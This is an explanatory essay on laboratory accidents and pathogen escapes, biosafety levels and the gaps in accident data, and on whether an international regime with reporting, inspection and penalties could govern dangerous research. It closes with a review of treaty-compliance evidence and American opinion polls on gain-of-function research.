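# Can laboratory accidents and dangerous research be regulated internationally, and is an imperfect regime worth having?

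## Laboratory accidents, dangerous research and the rules that exist

Biological laboratories keep and study the bacteria and viruses that cause disease. Most vaccines and diagnostic tests depend on this work. Occasionally there is an accident, such as a worker pricking a finger or a vial containing the wrong virus. Most accidents harm nobody, or only the worker. A few have infected people or animals far from the laboratory. An accident with a sufficiently contagious virus could harm people in every country, including countries with no such laboratory and no say in the work.

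That last possibility makes laboratory safety an international question. States regulate their own laboratories unevenly and agree on very little. Supporters of common rules argue that hardly anyone wants an accidental pandemic, so states have a reason to agree on rules and enforce them, even if enforcement is hard. Sceptics reply that nobody can enforce such rules worldwide, and that research will move to wherever the rules do not apply. This disagreement raises the practical question of what an incomplete regime would be worth. A regime here means the rules, bodies and practices by which states govern something together, with or without a treaty. Judging any of this requires knowing roughly what accidents happen, how often, and who already has authority over the laboratories.

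### Accidents, escapes and containment levels

A laboratory accident is an unintended exposure, infection or release arising from research. It is an escape if the organism reaches people or animals outside the laboratory. Published counts often use broader definitions that include hospital testing, student teaching and vaccine manufacture, so a total means little unless the reader knows which activities it covers.

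Biosafety protects workers, the public and the environment against accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity protects against loss, theft and deliberate misuse. These definitions come from *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Biosafety and biosecurity overlap in practice, since a freezer without an inventory is a problem for both, but accidents fall under biosafety.

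American guidance sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels, and many other countries use a similar scale:

- Level 1 is for organisms not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. Staff wear coats and gloves and work at an open bench.
- Level 2 is for organisms of moderate risk, which can cause illness if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin. Any step that could splash or create a fine spray takes place inside a ventilated safety cabinet.
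- Level 3 is for organisms that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease. All work takes place in a cabinet, and staff may need respirators.
- Level 4 is for organisms with a high risk of airborne transmission that cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists. The rooms are airtight, filters clean the outgoing air, and staff may have to wear full-body suits.

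Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, note that level 3 includes both small hospital laboratories doing routine diagnosis and large research centres running potentially high-consequence experiments on wild animals.

### The few experiments that could start a pandemic

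Dangerous research is legitimate research that could accidentally cause mass harm outside the laboratory. Most research on pathogens, even deadly ones, does not meet this definition. Anthrax, for example, hardly ever passes from one person to another, so a release harms only those who breathe in the spores. A pathogen can start a pandemic only if it spreads easily among people and most of them lack immunity.

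The containment level is a poor guide to whether an organism meets those conditions. Manheim and Lewis recount in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) that in 2004 and 2005 a private company sent thousands of laboratories around the world a kit to test whether they could identify influenza strains. The kit was supposed to contain a harmless strain but instead contained the virus that caused the 1957 pandemic, to which most younger people presumably had no immunity. Nobody was infected, but for a time ordinary laboratories held the virus without their staff knowing.

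Much of the public argument is about gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Biologists do this constantly and mostly harmlessly, for example when they make a bacterium produce a drug. The dispute is only about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, for instance by helping it spread.

American policy has two easily confused categories that are close to dangerous research as defined above. "Dual use research of concern" is research whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A separate policy covers research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which comes much closer to the definition above. As GAO describes it, that policy applies to federally funded research, so it does not cover a company that funds the same experiment itself.

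### What the accident counts contain

No institution collects reports of laboratory accidents worldwide, so researchers rely on published accounts. For their 2023 *Lancet Microbe* review, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched the medical literature and three specialist databases for reports in English, Chinese and German. In 94 reports, they found 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They also classed 16 incidents as escapes.

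About half of the 309 (154) had *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those belonged to a single outbreak among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved organisms from the highest of the four hazard groups. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of the cases. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309, which probably reflects how much laboratory work Americans do and publish at least as much as how carefully they do it.

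Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues counted, only four are known to have infected people or animals beyond the facility and its own staff, according to their table and the accounts behind it. These were SARS in Beijing, foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, brucellosis in Lanzhou, and a laboratory strain of polio in India, with eight or ten cases. The count also includes four releases that never got past the laboratory's outer barrier. Three more were mistaken shipments of live anthrax or bird flu to other laboratories, with no known infections.

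Manheim and Lewis counted events rather than patients, and included only those involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They found 71 from 1975 to 2016 through a search they call non-systematic, which drew on journals, books, press reports and documents that outsiders obtained from US agencies and universities. Most were research accidents, but the list also includes Rhodesia's alleged use of anthrax in the late 1970s, the 1979 leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, the anthrax letters of 2001 and a case as minor as three missing laboratory mice. Dividing 71 by the number of years would therefore give a figure with no clear meaning.

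Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections in 250 reports for 2000 to 2024. That is more than double the earlier total, though the period is about three years longer. The increase probably reflects a wider search rather than a sudden rise in accidents. The researchers attribute 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths to clinical ones. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, have compiled 1,126 incidents dating from 1900 onwards.

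### Why nobody knows the rate

Almost everyone involved in a laboratory accident has a reason to keep quiet. According to Manheim and Lewis, the worker expects blame, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government that paid for the work fears for its reputation. In most countries, according to Ross and Harper, no law requires anyone to document or report an accidental breach. Where a laboratory does have to keep a record, that record often stays within the laboratory. Some people don't know they were infected until a routine blood test shows antibodies. If a disease is already circulating in the town, it is hard to tell whether a technician caught it at work.

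An anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012 gives a rare indication of how many laboratory infections go unpublished. The public record held three infections, none involving an organism from the second-highest hazard class. Manheim and Lewis report that respondents disclosed a further 74 to 95, of which 19 to 26 involved that class. That is about 25 to 30 unpublished infections for each public one. The survey covered only one country and mixed clinical with research laboratories, so the ratio can't be applied worldwide, but it does show that published cases shouldn't be treated as anything close to a full count.

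Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of people doing the work, and most of the world lacks that too. The United States comes closest to having both figures, because its law requires reports on a list of especially dangerous organisms. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, with no deaths and no onward spread. About 10,600 people had approved access to the listed organisms in 2010. If that workforce had been steady, the rate would be between one and two infections per 10,000 workers a year. Canada also has a national reporting system, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections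 over those years. But legal duties do not guarantee prompt reports. Three workers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease, from a strain they had thought was harmless, and the university broke the law by reporting it late.

No one can infer a trend from the published totals either. Surveys up to 1976 counted nearly 4,000 infections, compared with 309 for 2000 to 2021. Better practice may explain part of the fall, but the earlier researchers asked laboratory staff about unpublished accidents and the later ones did not, as Ross and Harper point out.

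Small accidents are probably under-reported more than large ones, because an outbreak with thousands of patients is hard to hide. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the known escapes by the Belgian ratio. But the source of a large outbreak can still remain unknown, as happened with the influenza of 1977.

### Four escapes and how far they spread

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus that had last circulated around 1950 reappeared and infected millions of people worldwide. Influenza viruses change constantly, so the return of such an old strain suggested that it came from a stored sample. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action reintroduced the virus. It is still disputed whether the source was an accident in weapons-related or other research, a trial of a live-virus vaccine, or a deliberate release. A vaccine trial would not, strictly speaking, have been a laboratory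 leak. The harm was limited because most people over 20 had been exposed to related strains and kept some immunity.

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread internationally in 2003 and then stopped circulating, but infections at three laboratories brought it back. In Singapore, in August 2003, a student became infected after SARS virus contaminated a sample of another virus. In Taiwan that December, a researcher in a level 4 laboratory leaned into a transport cabinet to clean up a spill without the right protective equipment, and then flew abroad to a conference. The authorities quarantined 95 of his contacts, and neither he nor the Singapore student is known to have infected anyone. In Beijing, in the spring of 2004, two people who did not work on SARS caught it independently, probably from a batch of virus that colleagues had failed to inactivate properly before moving it out of high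 containment. The disease spread to other people, and one researcher's mother died. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed, while Ross and Harper count nine cases.

In 2007, wastewater containing live foot-and-mouth virus most likely leaked from old, damaged drains at a government animal-health laboratory at Pirbright in southern England. Vehicles then carried contaminated soil to a nearby farm, and the disease spread to several others. No people fell ill, but farmers lost about 2,000 animals to culling, and the European Union banned British exports of livestock and meat. The official review described a "creeping degradation of standards" at the site.

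The largest outbreak firmly traced to an accident at a laboratory or vaccine plant began in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019. A plant there was making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that can cause long illness in people. It used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its waste gas. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had recorded 10,528 cases. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, so the outbreak was limited to those who had inhaled the bacteria.

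What escaped mattered more than how badly the laboratory had failed. Lanzhou released enough bacteria to infect a small town and the damage stayed local, whereas the 1977 virus may have needed only one infected person to go round the world. Lanzhou was also a factory accident, and 1977 may have been a vaccine trial. Rules confined to dangerous research would have missed the first and possibly the second. (None of the four depends on the origin of COVID-19, which remains undetermined.)

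### How many high-containment laboratories exist

There is no world register of level 4 laboratories, and the counts disagree. In February 2026, GAO found operating level 4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan, with four more countries planning or building them, but it did not give the number of laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, September 2026) cites three totals. Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 laboratories in 34 countries. Global Biolabs, a mapping project at King's College London, counted 69 in 27 countries in 2023. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported 43. Merler and colleagues cite 38, based on data from 2010 and 2011.

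The King's College figure includes laboratories still under construction, but that explains only part of the gap. Independent counts have differed even for the United States, an open country with a reporting law. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 level 4 laboratories there, five of them unfinished or unconfirmed, while GAO reported five in all. Uncertainty about the rest of the world is therefore unsurprising. It is safest to say that about 20 countries run at least one level 4 laboratory and that there are between 40 and 110 such laboratories worldwide.

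There are far more laboratories at level 3 than at level 4. Garbuglia and colleagues cite 3,515 level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. More than nine in ten of the countries with a level 3 laboratory have no guidelines on dual-use research. A worldwide rule that covered level 3 would have to apply to thousands of sites, many of them in countries that would be writing such rules for the first time.

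### Who regulates what

Binding rules come almost entirely from national law, and even a single country's rules can be a patchwork. In the United States, the main biosafety manual is advisory, while the guidelines on genetic engineering bind institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health for such research. The rules with real legal force cover the "select agents", the list of especially dangerous organisms mentioned earlier. Anyone who keeps them must normally register, pass security checks and report any exposure or loss at once, and federal inspectors may arrive without notice.

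To see how other countries compare, GAO took ten components from the American manual, including risk assessment, staff training and inventory management. It then looked for matching language in the public documents of ten members of the G20 group of large economies.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
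| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Countries, including China, agree on the basics more widely than one might expect, but they agree less on precautions for the most dangerous work. In nine of the ten components, GAO also listed extra American precautions for high-risk organisms and research, and only Australia, Canada and China had comparable language for most of them.

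GAO compared only public documents and did not examine whether anyone follows or enforces them, so the table should not be used to rank countries by safety. A country could score ten out of ten without following its own documents. GAO also used the American rules as a yardstick, without claiming that they are the best. Japan's zeros show the limits of the method. The documents that GAO found there on general laboratory work deal with genetically modified organisms, while Japanese universities publish their own safety manuals.

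The strongest international instrument is the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state. A government must notify WHO of any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, whatever its source, and a single case of SARS or of a new type of human influenza always qualifies. An infection like the one in Singapore would therefore be notifiable today. But the duty covers only disease events, so it does not apply to a torn suit or a failed filter that makes nobody ill, even though safety engineers most want reports of such near misses. The Regulations also carry no penalty for a state that fails to report.

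In May 2024 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk that urges governments to strengthen their oversight of laboratories. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but does not set safety rules for legitimate laboratories.

The remaining instrument is ISO 35001, a voluntary standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019. A laboratory that follows it assesses risks before starting work, keeps a register of incidents, checks that inactivation kills the organism, and reviews everything again when a new pathogen arrives. Several of the escapes described above involved failures in these steps. But Garbuglia and colleagues report that few laboratories have adopted the standard, and many countries license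 laboratories without it. It also does not fully cover the building itself, and the problem at Pirbright was leaking drains. Ross and Harper raise two problems with making one standard compulsory everywhere. Precautions that suit a country free of foot-and-mouth disease may be wasteful where the disease is already common, and tighter rules achieve little if nobody enforces them.

No international body registers high-containment laboratories or requires governments to report laboratory accidents as such. The smallpox and polio viruses have special arrangements, but nobody inspects high-containment laboratories in general across borders. A government that wants to know how many level 4 laboratories its neighbour runs, and what has gone wrong in them, has much the same sources as the researchers: published papers, press reports and whatever the neighbour chooses to disclose.

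## What would make an international regime enforceable

Governments could sign a treaty requiring them all to report laboratory accidents and still learn nothing new about each other's laboratories. If a country reported nothing, the others could not tell whether its laboratories were safe or its officials were hiding accidents. Both sides of the debate tend not to distinguish between several properties that such a treaty might have.

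### Binding, verifiable, enforceable and effective

A rule is legally binding if a state that breaks it breaks the law. It is verifiable if others can gather enough evidence to judge whether a state is keeping it. It is enforceable if others are likely to detect a breach and the violator then loses more than it gained. It is effective if it leads to fewer or smaller accidents than would have happened without it.

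The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but barely verifiable. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) reports the US government's assessment that Russia and North Korea run secret weapons programmes in breach of the convention, which has no inspectors to check this. The Soviet Union had already joined the convention when it concealed a 1979 outbreak of anthrax that had leaked from its weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people.

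*The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, recommends keeping level 4 laboratories away from large cities. Three-quarters of the laboratories on the King's College map are in urban areas. Anyone could check on a map whether governments followed this advice, but a government that ignored it would break no law.

A binding treaty with official monitoring can still fail. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, governments report regularly to a committee of experts. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, nevertheless associates the convention with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face little penalty for breaking their word.

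Enforcing a rule doesn't guarantee that it will be effective, because the rule may be a poor one. According to Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, many current laboratory practices have no evidence behind them or are out of proportion to the risk. Punishing laboratories for skipping a useless precaution wouldn't prevent infections. Even if a precaution works, that doesn't prove that a treaty requiring it is worthwhile. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* makes this point about smoking. Many of the policies the treaty promotes reduce smoking where countries adopt them, but that doesn't show whether countries needed a treaty to adopt them.

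### The four parts of enforcement

Enforcement needs a rule with a clear scope, a way to detect breaches, someone entitled to judge them, and a consequence that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule.

An international regime can be enforced only if its scope is clear enough to establish a breach. In February 2025 the journal *Cell* published work by virologists in China who had found relatives of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, in stored bat samples. They had grown one of the viruses in human airway cells, two levels below the strictest containment. Other prominent virologists called the precautions inadequate. A spokesperson for the journal replied that such decisions belong to the lead scientist and the institution, and that the researchers had broken none of the journal's rules. The molecular biologist Alina Chan recounts the case in a New York Times essay of August 2026 (published in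 Spanish by La Nación as *Advertencia de una experta*). She agrees with the journal and writes that hardly any rules apply to such work in China or the United States. A ban on all "gain-of-function research" would be far too broad to solve the problem. The rules have to be specific enough for two inspectors to reach the same answer about the same experiment, which probably means naming the viruses and the properties that nobody may give them.

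Laboratory violations are harder to detect than many weapons, because a missile silo shows up on satellite photographs while a skipped decontamination step leaves no trace outside the building. Chan's essay also describes a 2025 case at Fort Detrick, a site in Maryland with some of the highest-containment laboratories in the United States. A worker there found a large hole in an airtight suit, and investigators concluded that somebody had damaged it on purpose but could not establish who. They also found serious breaches of safety protocol unrelated to the suit. US inspectors may arrive without notice, but Chan thinks these breaches would probably have stayed hidden without the sabotage investigation.

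Someone then has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. Within a country, a regulator or a court can do this. Between countries there is often no such body, so if one government accuses another and the other denies it, the dispute goes unresolved. Whoever decides also needs to be somewhat independent of the research. Chan objects that the scientists who run risky experiments and the agencies that fund them now largely judge themselves.

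A government can penalize laboratories in its own country. Fort Detrick's laboratory, for example, stayed shut for almost six months. The written penalties in an American policy of July 2026 are harsher. An institution that fails to report research covered by the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to The Defender, an advocacy outlet critical of gain-of-function research. Governments have no such authority over each other. They can withhold trade, aid, research money or membership in an international body, but doing so also harms them.

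### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a calculating violator when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a laboratory saves $1 million by running an experiment at level 2 when the rules require level 3, and the fine is $5 million. If inspectors catch one such breach in ten, the expected fine is $500,000, so the laboratory still gains by cheating. The expected fine exceeds the savings only if inspectors catch more than one breach in five.

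Deterrence depends on the chance that a violator actually pays the fine, so weak judges or unwilling enforcers can undermine it even when inspectors are good. Suppose inspectors catch 30 per cent of breaches, judges uphold half of those cases, and the authorities collect the fine in half of the cases upheld. Only 7.5 per cent of violators would then pay, the expected fine would fall to $375,000, and the fine itself would have to exceed $13.3 million to deter.

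Nobody chooses to have an accident, so penalties work by influencing whether laboratories take precautions and whether they report accidents afterwards. Suppose reporting an accident costs a laboratory $2 million in lost grants and bad publicity. If it hides the accident and is caught, it loses the same $2 million and pays a $5 million fine. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, hiding costs $1.4 million on average, which is less than reporting, so the laboratory hides the accident. Now suppose its funders promise not to withdraw money after a prompt report, which cuts the cost of reporting to $500,000. Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding, without more inspectors or a larger fine. A regime that punished accidents as harshly as concealment would remove this incentive to report.

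The formula assumes that whoever decides can estimate the odds and will personally bear the loss. That describes a university or a company better than a state. A government that believes a programme is vital to its security may value the gain above any penalty others would be willing to impose.

### What "impossible" could mean

The claim that worldwide enforcement is impossible could be about technical feasibility, political feasibility or compliance. The technical claim is that no inspector or instrument could detect breaches, which trials of inspection methods can test. The political claim is that governments would never agree to the rule or to anyone checking it, and votes and negotiating records bear on that. The compliance claim is a prediction that governments would sign and then break their word, and the best evidence on it is how they have behaved under comparable treaties.

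A rule can face some of these obstacles and not others. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, so a rule requiring them to do so is technically feasible. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article of April 2026, finds a legal basis for such a duty in existing instruments, including the BWC, which would need only clarification. But it judges consensus difficult in the current geopolitical climate. A duty to report near misses would be hard to enforce, because outsiders would struggle to notice an omission, but governments might well accept it for that reason.

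The strongest recent evidence on political feasibility is the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's member states adopted in May 2025. They negotiated it in the aftermath of COVID-19, when interest in preventing another pandemic was very high. RAND counts two references to laboratory biological risk management in the agreement. In *Pandemic Powers Without a Pandemic Autopsy*, Bate and Thakur, both critics of the agreement, note that it calls its own implementation mechanism "non-punitive" and lets it issue only non-binding recommendations. This is strong evidence against a universal regime with penalties in the near future. It doesn't tell us whether inspectors could do the job if governments let them in, and governments can change their positions much faster than engineers can solve a detection problem.

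### Whether treaties need sanctions

If most governments keep their promises, a regime could do without much of this machinery. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally do keep their treaties and that most breaches are not calculated cheating. Often the parties read ambiguous wording differently, or a government lacks the money, staff or control over its territory to do what it promised. Sanctions are little use against either problem. Fining a country that has no engineers able to certify an air filter, for example, does not provide it with any. The Chayeses preferred to make each party's conduct visible to the rest, settle disputes about meaning and help those who fall behind.

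Many treaties now have bodies of roughly this kind. *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) describes these "non-compliance mechanisms" as an in-house and arguably better alternative to taking a state to court.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high but thought it proved little, because most treaties ask governments to do hardly more than they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a government would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each government more reason to cheat while everyone else complies, so it needs a larger penalty. In the formula above, a deep treaty has a large gain from breach.

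*Improving Security through International Biosafety Norms* (Gronvall, Shearer and colleagues, 2016) examined ten countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and found that all ten had national biosafety guidelines and a body to oversee them. If a treaty had required only guidelines and a regulator, all ten would have complied from the first day without changing anything. The paper also found that national rules did not adequately cover the pathogens most likely to cause an outbreak beyond the laboratory. A treaty requiring adequate rules for those pathogens would have required countries to change, so their compliance record would be informative.

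Measuring depth is difficult because governments choose which treaties to join. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that treaties may largely screen for states already inclined to comply, whose good behaviour researchers then credit to the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, and that correcting for selection made little difference to the disputed results.

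Both accounts are probably right about laboratories, but for different breaches. The Chayeses better explain why a poorly funded level 3 laboratory lets its ventilation fail, and a maintenance budget is the better remedy. The argument made by Downs and his colleagues fits a rich state that hides an experiment because it values the result, and training courses will not dissuade it. Penalties alone, however, would give poor countries a reason to stay out of the regime or conceal their failures.

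### What a review of 53 treaties found

The broadest statistical evidence on sanctions comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries and found 224 studies. Only 82 reported enough detail to be pooled in a meta-analysis. These covered 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. The outcomes ranged from trade flows to child labour, so the researchers converted them to a common statistical scale.

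Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. They then compared four features of treaty design: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, confirms that they planned to examine enforcement before they began, so the finding did not come from searching the data for patterns.

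Two other results complicate this apparent support for Downs and his colleagues. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, as Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Traders and banks may have their own reasons to want the rules kept. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signature than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this suggests that negotiation itself changes behaviour, through public attention and contact between officials. It could equally mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

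The evidence has serious limits. Governments were not assigned to treaties at random, and those that accept sanctions may already be the most committed, which is the problem von Stein raised. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties either failed or were never rigorously studied. Their advice that treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" is therefore stronger than their data support. The common scale also makes it impossible to tell how much harm a sanction prevents. None of the 53 treaties dealt with laboratory accidents.

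Treaties negotiated by smaller groups worked better, especially, according to Poirier, when the group had fewer than about five countries. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. Most proposals for laboratory rules would go through WHO, which has 194 members, though a few states could also start on their own.

### Five proposals, from weakest to strongest

The proposals now in circulation differ mainly in how many of the four parts they supply.

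| Proposal | Clear scope | Detection | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of level 4 laboratories | Yes | Governments declare their own | None | None |
| RAND: mandatory accident reports | If states define "accident" | Self-reports and voluntary assessments | None | None |
| Decroly and colleagues: common standards and oversight | Partly | Shared incident records | Funders, reviewers and journals | Loss of a grant or publication |
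| Chan: independent regulator, in the United States only | Yes | Compulsory reports and independent investigations | The regulator | Power to stop work |
| International body able to forbid experiments | Yes | Only with a right to inspect | The body itself | Only if states impose one |

RAND proposes that WHO keep the register. If that proves too ambitious, existing programmes that help countries secure dangerous pathogens could count the laboratories. Although a register cannot reveal a laboratory that its government chooses to hide, it would provide a denominator for accident rates. It would also replace the competing estimates, such as Chan's of at least 53 level 4 laboratories in 22 countries.

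RAND proposes mandatory reporting modelled on the International Health Regulations. It also proposes a voluntary assessment of each country's laboratories every other year, modelled on the reviews of outbreak readiness that WHO already runs with outside experts. The assessments would help governments that want to improve, but they would give nobody the right to enter a laboratory whose government refuses. A reporting duty copied from the Regulations would, like them, carry no penalty for non-compliance.

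*Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty specialists from thirteen countries, puts more weight on the research system. According to a summary by the European biosafety association EBSA, it calls for harmonised regulation, better risk assessment, wider use of ISO 35001 and a common format for reporting work at biosafety levels 3 and 4. It also suggests a secure channel for sharing accidents and near misses and a "biological black box", presumably a protected record that investigators could open after an accident, like an aircraft's. Funders, reviewers and journals would act as gatekeepers. This would provide a judge and a consequence without a treaty, and the consequence would fall on the scientist who made the decision. But the *Cell* case shows that a journal can enforce only the policies it has,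 and these gatekeepers have little power over a company or military laboratory that needs neither grants nor publications.

Chan's regulator would have all four parts. As The Defender describes her plan, it would draw partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and apply one standard whoever pays for the work. It would oversee a virus from collection in the wild to modification in the laboratory, and move the riskiest work to secure sites away from cities. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues had already proposed an independent American authority in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025). By contrast, the July 2026 policy does not fully cover privately funded research, and its reviewers cannot bind the agency that funds the work. Chan's regulator would have no authority abroad. But she points out that the United States supplies much of the world's money, materials and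 journals for this research, so American conditions could reach some foreign laboratories.

An international body that could forbid experiments has only been proposed. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told a US Senate subcommittee in 2022 that the most dangerous subset of gain-of-function research needs an additional, international layer of oversight. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* had earlier proposed a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, with a body of experts and a review mechanism. These experts could rule on whether an experiment may go ahead, but unless states also gave them the right to enter laboratories, they would learn of a forbidden experiment from a publication, a leak or an outbreak. Governments would still have to impose any punishment. Patrick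 and Barton, writing about the BWC, suggest that like-minded governments cooperate in penalising violators, which they could do without the violator's consent.

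## Whether public opposition to laboratory disasters leads to rules

Even a bare register of level 4 laboratories needs governments that are willing to fill it in. Optimists expect that willingness because hardly anyone wants an accidental pandemic. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. People nearly everywhere oppose research that risks mass death by accident.
2. Governments turn that opposition into policy.
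3. States that share the aversion can agree on common rules.
4. They can enforce what they have agreed.

The first two premises concern domestic politics, so opinion polls and past disputes can test them. Optimists don't strictly need premise 2, since ministers can die in a pandemic too and might want rules without any pressure from voters. But the argument would then depend entirely on what governments want for themselves, rather than on public opinion.

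### Opposing a disaster and opposing an experiment

Even the virologists who run the most disputed experiments don't want a laboratory to start a pandemic, so asking people whether they want that would be pointless. Premise 1 is about research, and a person who dreads a pandemic will oppose a particular experiment only if they also believe that it adds noticeably to the danger and that its results don't justify the extra risk.

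Two people who dread pandemics equally can disagree about whether an experiment should go ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experiment has one chance in 100,000 of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so the expected toll is 100 deaths. Someone who thinks the results will speed up a vaccine and save 1,000 lives should want it to go ahead, while someone who expects no medical benefit should want it stopped. If the chance of a pandemic is really one in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 10,000 deaths and the first person should oppose the experiment too.

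Nobody knows how likely a gain-of-function study is to start an outbreak. In 2014 the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a co-author used data on laboratory infections to argue that each study carries a small but real chance of setting off a chain of transmission. Prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the data and overstated the risk, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that some researchers doubt any risk-benefit assessment could settle the matter, partly because data are missing and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others answer that scientists in other fields routinely assess risks from incomplete data.

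The benefits are just as disputed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird-flu studies that started the modern controversy in 2011, says his work showed that countries should keep stockpiles of bird-flu vaccine. Lipsitch doubts that such findings apply outside the laboratory. He points to a mutation that crippled a common influenza strain when virologists inserted it. As the strain went on evolving in people, the same mutation later gave it an advantage, and a drug-resistant version spread around the world. The critique *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* adds that none of the experiments its opponents cite as creating or enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. That is a demanding test, because a better decision about which vaccine to stockpile would not count as a new product.

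### What Americans told pollsters

Three American polls from 2021, when the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 was in the news, found that between 31 and 55 per cent of respondents opposed gain-of-function research. Goodman and Baden-Mayer (2021), who campaign against this research, cited the 55 per cent figure in an article for the conservative site Townhall. The 31 per cent figure comes from Rasmussen Reports' *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth* (2021). Schulte reported the third poll in *Poll*, an article for The Hill.

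| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Park Strategies, in Goodman and Baden-Mayer | April 2021, 1,000 voters | Whether to defund gain-of-function research | 55% defund |
| Rasmussen Reports | 6–7 June 2021, 1,000 likely voters | Whether the US government should fund gain-of-function virus research | 34% yes, 31% no, 35% not sure |
| Hill-HarrisX, in Schulte | 29–30 June 2021, 950 registered voters | Continue work with viruses to seek cures, even if it might create deadlier mutations, or stop, even if vaccines and cures come more slowly | 67% continue, 33% stop |

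The Hill-HarrisX question mentioned cures in both options, so it measured whether people would accept some danger in exchange for medicine. It included no estimate of how likely a deadlier virus was to escape or how many people it might kill. The two answers add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that respondents had to pick one. When Rasmussen let people say they were not sure, that was the most common answer.

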